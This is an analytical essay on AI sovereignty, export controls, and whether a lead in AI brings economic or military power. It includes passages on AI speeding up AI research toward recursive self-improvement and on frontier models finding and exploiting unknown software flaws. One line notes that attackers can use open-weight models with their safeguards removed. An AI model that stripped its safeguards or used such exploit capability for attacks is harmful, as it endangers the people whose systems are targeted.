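On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and opened them to public comment until 15 November. The controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but would exempt foreigners' access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using models that stayed on the company's computers.

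According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on China's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Less sensitive but still important models would need an export licence.

The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases, so it would not affect Chinese models that other countries have already downloaded. Access to future models is less certain. The ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that developers may need permission to publish some new weights. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access that could cover unreleased models.

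### What can go wrong for a country that rents

The June order left customers unable to get Fable 5 from another supplier or sue for breach of contract, the usual remedies when a company loses a supplier. Anthropic had to obey, so the model disappeared from all the large cloud platforms at once. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers had planned for supplier failure, but not for a withdrawal that the supplier could not legally reverse.

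The immediate harm was probably small. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and other models could do most of the same work. But on 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, a second American developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Renting from two American companies therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

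Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two American models independently has a 4 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and that there is also a 3 per cent chance that Washington blocks both. The chance of losing both is then about 3.2 per cent, nearly all of it from the risk that Washington blocks them. Adding a third model from another country, with an unrelated 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable, would reduce the chance of losing all three to about 0.3 per cent.

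Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. Similarly, a US presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs national-security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers.

### Running open-weight models at home

If a country runs a model on its own computers, a foreign government can't switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for this and other kinds of AI sovereignty available to countries without a frontier developer.

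| What the country controls | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign model |
| Data and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
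| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

The weights are free, but running the largest models takes many expensive chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, so the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. A system of that size would cost about $4 million at roughly $60,000 a chip, the amount Mistral borrowed per chip for its data centre near Paris. A government with many users would need many such systems.

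A country with its own computers still depends on foreign chips, usually Nvidia's. An export ban wouldn't disable chips already installed, so the country would have time to respond, but its equipment would gradually fall behind. The country would also depend on foreign developers to keep publishing their models' weights.

Both China and the United States could restrict access to even the current Chinese models. In July Trivium China, a research firm, observed that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of its open models abroad just as Washington was moving to limit their use in the United States. An ally that ran Chinese models on American chips might have to comply with both governments' rules. It should at least store its own copy of the weights, because a download site can close as suddenly as a rented service.

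### Bargaining for access

A government can also try to negotiate guaranteed access. At the G7 summit in June, Macron discussed supplying advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). An agreement could require published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies. That would protect a country from being caught in an order aimed at someone else, which is roughly what happened in June. It would give much less protection in a quarrel with Washington, which would then have a reason to break the agreement.

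AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could make itself harder to cut off by hosting computing power that American developers need. They do need it, since Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a competitor. But Anthropic had to comply with the June order even though it hurt its own business. A country that hosted a developer's chips would gain an influential ally in Washington, but the developer would still have to obey the US government.

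A country that controls a chokepoint in the AI supply chain can make a stronger threat. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes lithography machines, and South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Either country could respond to losing access to American models by withholding products that American companies need, and that possibility might deter Washington from cutting off access.

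Withholding lithography machines would reduce chip production only over years, while Washington can cut off a model in an evening. Withholding memory would hurt sooner, because Nvidia needs a steady supply for new chips, but South Korea would lose its most profitable exports. Neither step would give the country taking it a model to use during the dispute. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration hesitate.

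### Pooling resources

Several countries could jointly build a frontier model that none of them could afford alone. After the June order, Fortune (2026) reported a proposal for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. AI Frontiers compares the idea to the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that four European countries developed jointly.

Countries that pooled a tenth of the AI chips outside the United States and China at the end of 2025 could train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in about two and a half months, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed. A jointly built model that follows behind the frontier is therefore technically possible. But the owners of those chips already use them for other things. The countries would also have to agree in advance who could use the model in an emergency. Otherwise, each would depend on its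 partners instead of on Washington.

### What governments are building

The CNAS index shows which of these options governments have chosen. It counts AI projects that a government backs with substantial public money, ties to national strategic interests, and uses to build domestic computing, models or data. Each project counts once, whatever its size, so a $4.2 million computing grant in Cape Town counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud.

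CNAS published the index in April 2026 and updated it in August with data up to June. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 41 new projects in the first half of the year, which brought the total to 184 in 67 countries and the EU. If the April version included none of the 41, the index grew by about 29 per cent between the two versions. Governments had added more projects, 51, in the second half of 2025, so the June order can't explain most of the growth.

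About half of the infrastructure and model projects still have an American partner, and Nvidia provides the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects in both categories with no named foreign partner rose from 31 per cent in April to 37 per cent in August. This could mean that countries are becoming more independent, or only that some governments have stopped disclosing their suppliers.

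Most governments that build models adapt an existing one. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their starting point, 14 use Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but are now used in projects in six countries.

About 40 per cent of the model projects train their models from scratch, and all of those models are far behind the frontier. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models.

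### Is satellite navigation a good precedent?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Russia and China built their own systems, and so did Europe, which built Galileo despite being allied with Washington. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Allies may likewise want their own AI, even if Washington reassures them that they will have access to American models.

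Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is less helpful as a guide to what countries should build. Its engineers knew roughly how many satellites they needed and how accurate the signal had to be. The satellites need replacing, but a system that can locate a ship to within a metre will still be useful in 20 years, whereas a frontier model can fall behind in months.

Suppose keeping up with the frontier costs $1 billion in the first year and the cost then multiplies by 2.4 each year, the rate at which training costs have grown since 2016. Five years would cost about $56 billion, including $33 billion in the fifth year. If the country stopped paying after four years, its model would soon be outdated.

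A country that needs only a fixed level of ability faces falling costs instead. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, and a dollar buys 38 per cent more compute each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $17 million in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate more cautiously that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be reproduced for less than $10 million in 2026. On either estimate, a country can afford something like Galileo if it wants a dependable model for translation or office work, but it cannot afford to match the best model in the world.

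Encryption is a more encouraging precedent. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, but people could copy it so easily that the government had largely given up by 2000. Open-weight models also spread by copying. But a model such as Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive chips, while encryption runs on any laptop, so controls on hardware can still limit who uses the model.

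### Does using AI matter more than owning it?

For most countries, using AI well probably matters more than building a frontier model. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI that already exists. A government that spends money on training a model has less left to help hospitals, schools and small companies use one.

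Short interruptions also cost little if a country has a good fallback. Suppose AI adds 1 per cent to a country's output and the fallback preserves nine-tenths of that benefit. Losing the best model for 19 days would cost about 0.005 per cent of a year's output, or roughly $50 million for an economy the size of Poland's. That loss would not justify spending billions on a frontier developer.

The calculation assumes that interruptions come at random, but they may not. The June order concerned the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, an ability that other countries' cyber defenders want to use. If a new model made attacks much easier, Washington would have a stronger reason to restrict it just as foreign defenders needed it most. Attackers could still use stolen accounts or open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A dispute with the United States could also lead to a cut-off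 during a wider crisis, when a country has the least time to find a replacement.

A fallback would still help a great deal, because defenders don't need a frontier model to sort through security logs, review code or decide which flaws to fix first. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the attacks seen so far have mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software, so a country with little money would almost certainly gain more from fixing those than from training a model.

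The fallback would be weakest against an attacker with a newer model, which might find flaws that the defenders' model missed. A domestic frontier developer would close that gap, but hardly any country could sustain one. The others will have to bargain for early access to American models. In the spring of 2026, the EU waited about two months longer than the first American organisations to get Anthropic's earlier Mythos model.

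## Would a lead in AI bring lasting economic power?

Most countries would gain more from using AI than from building a frontier model, but the United States and China already build frontier models and spend heavily to stay ahead. The value of a lead to them depends mainly on how much AI speeds up economic growth. At the rate that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, thinks most likely, an eight-month lead would be worth less than 1 per cent of a year's output. It would be worth far more if AI made growth explosive, or if the leader's AI improved itself faster than rivals could copy it.

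### What could "knowledge supremacy" mean?

Schmidt used the phrase without saying what a country would do with its knowledge, or how it would stop others from having it too. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, offered a way to think about both questions in *States and Markets* (1988). She argued that some states have structural power, or "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). This power comes from control over security, production and credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. A state has power over knowledge if it influences what researchers discover, who may learn about it, and on what terms. Strange thought that being able to deny knowledge to others often mattered as much as being able to pass it on.

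*Strangely inspired* (Haggart and Germain, 2025) acknowledges that Susan Strange's work has faded from current debates, but her work fits AI well. When the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June 2026, it denied them a tool for producing knowledge, which matters more than any single discovery.

Following Strange, a country would have knowledge supremacy if, over several generations of models, its AI produced valuable knowledge that rivals could not match and the country gained more from that knowledge than they did. It could gain more either by using the knowledge more widely or by controlling who else could use it.

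Older measures of knowledge cover only the first test, and they favour China. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that China produced more than 35 per cent of papers in top-tier journals in 2022, more than the United States or the EU. China also received nearly 70 per cent of AI patents granted in 2024–25. About 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, and 32 per cent for American ones. But anyone can read a paper or a patent, so a country can lead in both without controlling much.

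### What does a country gain from published mathematics?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from a model it had not released. Retraction Watch, which tracks errors in research, counted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the release included computer-checkable versions of many proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

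The release is strong evidence that an American company can produce knowledge of this kind very quickly. But it gave the United States little control over that knowledge, because nobody can patent a theorem and mathematicians in China could read the proofs as soon as Americans could.

The United States may still gain more than other countries from a published discovery, because it can use it on a larger scale. Suppose one of the manuscripts contained a method that saved every AI data centre 1 per cent of its computing. China could use it too, but the United States has about seven times as much AI compute and would save about seven times as much.

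OpenAI also kept the model, so it can choose which problems to work on next and which answers to publish. American developers have already withheld some discoveries in cryptography. Knowledge kept private for a year could be worth more to its owner than a much larger body of published work.

For inventions such as drugs and materials, patents give the discoverer more control, and a lead of a few months could be enough to file first. Haggart and Tusikov (2023), in *The New Knowledge*, argue that strong intellectual property rights have concentrated the economic benefits of knowledge in fewer hands. But William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. Nearly all the rest went to their customers, many of whom live in other countries.

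### Does the inventor or the adopter gain more?

Scholars have two main theories of how a new technology changes the rank of nations. In the leading-sector theory, a technology creates a few fast-growing industries, and the country that innovates first dominates them and earns unusually high profits until others catch up. Those profits help pay for its rise. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who attributes past hegemony to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A 2024 IMF book review credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising the theory. Schmidt's argument that a few months' lead could bring a profound advantage is similar to this theory.

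Jeffrey Ding, who built the AI Potential Index described earlier, rejects this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve for decades and come to be used in nearly every industry. In his view, most of the gains come late and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely, even if another country invented it. Having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses therefore matters more than having a few brilliant inventors. Ding told a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had studied the historical cases for lessons about AI and found that they did not fit the standard account.

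| Period | Leader in prominent new industries | Economy that gained most | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | Britain, in cotton and iron | Britain | Skilled mechanics spread machinery through many trades |
| About 1870–1914 | Germany, in chemicals | United States | Wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| About 1960–2000 | Japan, in consumer electronics and memory chips | United States | Wider use of computers and more people trained in software |

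Britain fits both theories, because it led in inventing and using machines, but the timing favours Ding's. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam power added very little to British growth before 1830, more than half a century after James Watt patented his improved engine. Britain also tried to control access to its knowledge by restricting the emigration of skilled artisans until the 1820s and the export of machinery until the 1840s. But Samuel Slater left in 1789 and helped build a cotton industry in Rhode Island from designs he remembered.

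Germany is Ding's strongest example. Its companies made well over four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes before 1914. Yet by Angus Maddison's estimates, German output per person was about a quarter below Britain's in 1913, while American output per person had passed Britain's. The example is imperfect, because the United States was also strong in steel and electrical equipment, which were leading sectors too, and had far more land and raw materials.

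In the late 1980s Japanese companies sold about half the world's chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Japan then stagnated, while American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s as businesses learned to use computers. Japan's financial crash and ageing workforce are alternatives to Ding's explanation. A defender of the leading-sector view could also argue that the sectors that counted were software and microprocessors, in which Americans led, but if defenders can choose the leading sectors afterwards, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

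In these three cases, dominating a new industry wasn't enough to make a country the leading economy, and every country that did take the lead also used new technology widely. Three cases are too few to establish that invention hardly matters.

Electricity also shows why the gains come late. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate in testimony that older factories used belts to carry power from one large engine to every machine. Replacing that engine with an electric motor changed little. The gains came only after owners redesigned the building and the order of work around many small motors. American factories did not get half their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920, almost 40 years after the first central power stations opened.

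The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which enriched industrialising countries relative to the rest of the world, and presents American "dominance" as the way to benefit. The comparison supports Ding's argument at least as well, because Belgium, Germany and the United States started with British machines and also became rich.

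Ding's theory doesn't necessarily favour China, despite Beijing's policy of spreading AI through the whole economy. He argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If he is right, America's lead in AI models matters less than its companies' habit of buying software and hiring people who can adapt it.

### What is an eight-month lead worth?

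Suppose AI adds g to a country's yearly growth, and a rival gets the same benefit m months later. The leader's output is then ahead by:

lead = (1 + g)^(m/12) − 1

If AI adds 3 percentage points to annual growth, an eight-month delay costs about 2 per cent of output. If it adds 30 points, the delay costs about 19 per cent.

| AI adds, per year | 4-month delay | 8-month delay | 14-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
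| 1 point | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 3 points | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 10 points | 3.2% | 6.6% | 12% |
| 30 points | 9.1% | 19% | 36% |

The percentage loss stays the same as long as the delay does, because a rival eight months behind goes through the same growth eight months later. If the rival catches up, the loss disappears.

冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that Furman expects American labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, and rejects the 10 per cent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If AI also added one point to China's growth, an eight-month delay would cost China about 0.7 per cent of its output, or roughly $130 billion a year. But China's official growth rate has recently been about 2.5 points higher than America's, and at that pace it would make up the loss in about three months. If AI instead added 30 points to growth, making up the loss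 from the same delay would take about seven years.

The formula also applies to delays in adoption, which may be much longer. Suppose businesses in one country take three years to make good use of a new model, while businesses in a rival country take two. The rival's businesses will benefit four months sooner, even if their model arrives eight months later. Many countries can also rent the leader's model on the day it comes out, so their only delay is in learning to use it.

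### What have economists measured so far?

AI's measured productivity gains are small. According to Furman, American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, and AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total. Even if all of that came after the release of ChatGPT, it amounts to less than 0.15 points a year. At that rate, an eight-month delay would have reduced output by about 0.1 per cent.

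Federal Reserve economists reached a similar view in mid-2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI's effect on productivity appeared small so far, and that the recent improvement probably had causes that predated generative AI. Most companies still used AI lightly or not at all. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more pessimistic. He told 冯 that American productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from using workers and equipment more efficiently, and that this kind of efficiency had fallen in 2026.

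Others think larger gains are beginning. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported that one expert believed the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. In a J-curve, productivity can dip while companies pay to reorganise, then rise once the changes work. Furman accepts part of this argument. He thinks perhaps a tenth of companies have learned to get large gains from AI, some are losing productivity while they experiment, and most have not yet used it on a large scale. The history of electricity suggests that early gains would be low, so low gains today are weak evidence about the 2030s.

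The construction boom has a separate economic effect, which is also smaller than it looks. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. This raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, mainly because the United States imports about three-quarters of what the spending buys. Adding the rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6 per cent. Furman leaves productivity gains out of these estimates because the signs of them are "debatable and not large".

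The imports fit the leading-sector view poorly, since much of the money goes to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Share prices fit it better. Seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Investors evidently expect a few American companies to keep a large part of the gains, though they could be wrong. Many of those investors are also foreign, so some of the gains would go abroad.

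### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A lead in AI could grow much larger if AI companies use AI to do AI research. A better model can help build its successor, so the country with the best model could improve its AI faster than everyone else. Researchers call the full version of this process recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to The Rundown AI, the company weights each task by the time a person would need, and counts Claude as leading if it completes most of the task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplies some of the ratings, which is a weakness of the method. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes what developers should report to the public.

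OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a delegated research task without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers delegated different tasks in October than in March, so part of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also reports interviews in which researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

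OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. To estimate this, METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explained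 about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. But other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Anthropic published its mathematical measure of progress but withheld the information a rival could use, which is a good example of Strange's point about denying knowledge.

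### What would faster research do to China's lag?

If China starts six months behind and American developers then work at 1.9 times their old pace for a year, the final gap depends on whether Chinese developers speed up too.

| After one year | How long ago the US was at China's level | How long China needs to reach the current US level |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps its old pace | 9 months | 17 months |
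| China speeds up as much, six months later | 6 months | 6 months |

In the second case, the lag in months doesn't grow, although each month brings nearly twice as much progress. The lag in months grows only if the follower can't get the tools that sped up the leader. Chinese developers have capable agents of their own, though a shortage of chips could limit how many they run.

Estimates of the gap do not yet clearly show it widening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the faster pace of AI R&D to October 2025, yet the best tests put China about six months behind in July 2026. Chinese developers may have sped up as well. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so some of the American lead may also be hidden from outsiders.

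### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

RAND, the American research organisation, describes two views of what would happen if one country reached AGI first. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as they did with earlier technologies. In the other, AGI could let the leader make its lead permanent.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores the second possibility and calls its conclusions speculative. When countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy grows fastest, increasing its lead. Forethought calls this superexponential growth and suggests that AGI could cause it by letting machines build and improve more machines.

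In a simple example, a leading country has an output of 1 and a follower has 0.8. Each country's growth rate is 10 per cent a year multiplied by its current output, so the leader starts out growing at 10 per cent and the follower at 8.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 60% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 69% |
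| 9 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 78% |

If both had grown at a steady 10 per cent, the leader's share would have stayed at 56 per cent. The formula is not fully realistic, because it gives the leader infinite output in year ten. Land, energy or something else would have to slow growth before then, and the final shares depend on how long the acceleration lasts.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. It would presumably have to keep its chips, models and methods from other countries and give up much of the profit from selling them. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. If it alone gained 3 extra percentage points of growth a year, it would take about 35 years to outproduce the rest of the world combined, and with 30 extra points it would take about four. Both estimates hold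 only if other countries gain nothing from AI, although American companies earn money by selling it to them.

Whether methods leak is therefore crucial. In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that automated research would be much easier to keep secret, because no human employee would know the important details or could spy for a rival. That would remove one of the main ways knowledge has spread since Slater's time. Automation would also concentrate a country's research ability in a set of computer files. A rival that stole the files would get the automated researchers along with their discoveries, provided it had enough chips to run them.

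### How quickly can better AI become economic output?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously. But they think the speed of its effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fast, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This result is compatible with METR's estimate, because that estimate covers well-defined tasks.

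Mowshowitz reads the same evidence differently. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also admits that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how hard METR looked or what it found. If agents gain the research judgement they now lack, that would remove the limits Kapoor and colleagues found inside the laboratory, but not those outside it.

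Drug development, one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, illustrates how factors outside AI limit its benefits. Suppose finding a promising drug takes four years and testing it on patients takes eight. If AI made the first stage instant, a new drug would still take eight years instead of 12. If regulators then found a safe way to halve the testing time, perhaps with computer simulations, the total would fall to four years. The second change would save as much time as the first, and a country could make it with a rented AI model.

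## Would a lead in AI bring military power?

Armed forces, like businesses, need time to change how they work, so a country can lead in AI models without gaining much from them in war. AI could strengthen a military mainly by improving intelligence, planning and logistics, by guiding drones and other weapons, and by helping to break into computers and codes. Evidence from 2026 suggests that frontier models matter most for the last of these. For drones, cheap software and large factories matter more than frontier models.

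### Who benefits from a military invention?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on new technology at the Pentagon, proposed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that which countries benefit from an innovation depends on its cost, including whether civilian industry already makes most of the parts, and on how much an armed force must change its training, careers and command to use it well. Forces adapt more easily if they spend money on experiments, define their purpose broadly and are not too old and resistant to change.

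Rich and established powers benefit most from innovations that are expensive but need little reorganisation, while a poorer newcomer can overtake them if an innovation is cheap but disruptive. Aircraft carriers were both expensive and disruptive. Britain built the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its admirals saw carriers mainly as support for battleships. By 1941 the United States and Japan were using them better than Britain.

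The three military uses of AI differ on both counts.

| | Cost | Reorganisation needed | Need for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, planning and logistics | Moderate | Large, especially in headquarters | Some, mainly for planning and written reports |
| Drones and autonomous weapons | Low per weapon, high in total | Large, from factories to front-line units | Little so far |
| Cyber operations and code-breaking | Low for a state that has the model | Smaller, since specialist agencies exist | High against well-defended targets |

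### Intelligence, planning and logistics

Much military AI is older than today's frontier models. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the preface to Sullivan's monograph listed searching imagery, recognising patterns and controlling drone swarms as AI's military uses. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines information from many sensors and helps staff choose targets.

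In a 2024 study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven software, Emelia Probasco of CSET reported that about 20 people could match the work of a targeting cell that had needed roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes largely from exercises. The corps had also spent years changing its procedures around the software, so another army could not get the same result just by buying it.

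Militaries can use language models to summarise reports and compare plans. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though how much it contributed is unclear. According to Reuters, a team at Xi'an Technological University in China said that a system built on DeepSeek's model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work. The system's speed doesn't show that its assessments were accurate, and nobody has tested it in a war.

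A six-month lead in models probably matters little for summarising reports or scheduling repairs. Officials can also take months to approve a new model for classified networks, which could use up much of the lead.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that useful military AI can be cheap. Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024, many of them small attack drones costing about $500. RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. People steered most of these drones by video link, without AI.

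AI helps when jamming cuts that link. Software on a small chip can recognise a vehicle and keep the drone aimed at it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its chance of success:

| | Price | Chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
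|---|---|---|---|
| Drone without AI guidance | $500 | 15% | $3,300 |
| With a simple $100 guidance unit (assumed price) | $600 | 75% | $800 |
| With a $1,500 guidance kit | $2,000 | 75% | $2,700 |

The kit's price is roughly what the Pentagon agreed to pay in 2025, when it ordered 33,000 kits for Ukraine from Auterion for about $50 million. The calculation leaves out crews and failed launches, but it shows why a small improvement in software can be worth more than a better drone. Both armies also use a low-tech alternative to AI, drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them and so cannot be jammed.

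The drone war in Ukraine requires enormous quantities of batteries, motors, cameras and chips, which China is much better at making than the United States. It does not require frontier models. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's commercial drones, and both Russia and Ukraine have depended on Chinese parts. Frontier models might eventually help one commander direct thousands of drones, or help engineers design better ones, but there is little evidence of either in Ukraine so far.

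Ukraine also reorganised its forces. In 2024 it created a separate branch for uncrewed systems, and it later let units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on new equipment. Russia set up a specialist drone centre in 2024 and a separate branch in 2025, so Ukraine's organisational lead was also short.

### Can the American and Chinese armed forces adapt?

*Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) says the United States and China are competing in AI for goals that include a "revolution in military affairs." Horowitz's theory suggests that money is not the main obstacle for either country.

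In August 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Press reports at the deadline said that hundreds had been delivered. In late 2025 the Pentagon started a larger programme to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones for about $1 billion by 2027. Ukraine made that many in less than two months of 2024. The United States could easily afford more, but its armed forces have built careers, bases and budgets around small numbers of expensive crewed aircraft and ships.

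China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have an official goal of "intelligentised" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI. CSET researchers found 2,857 AI-related PLA contract notices from 2023 and 2024. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 displayed uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones. The notices and the parade show that the PLA is buying AI, but outsiders know little about how well its units use it.

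The PLA has been willing to reorganise. In April 2024 it abolished its eight-year-old Strategic Support Force and divided the work among separate forces for cyberspace, space and information networks. But it has not fought a major war since 1979, and investigations have removed many senior officers, including Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, in January 2026. Junior officers may be reluctant to experiment in such conditions, but leaders who distrust their officers may find autonomous weapons especially attractive.

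On this evidence, the United States has an advantage in using AI at headquarters, where it has years of practice, and China has an advantage in making drones. Neither advantage depends much on which country currently has the best AI model.

### Cyber operations

Frontier models matter more for hacking, because finding a way into a well-defended system is hard intellectual work. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic began letting selected organisations use it to secure their own software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it more capable at cyber tasks than earlier models.

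Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months.

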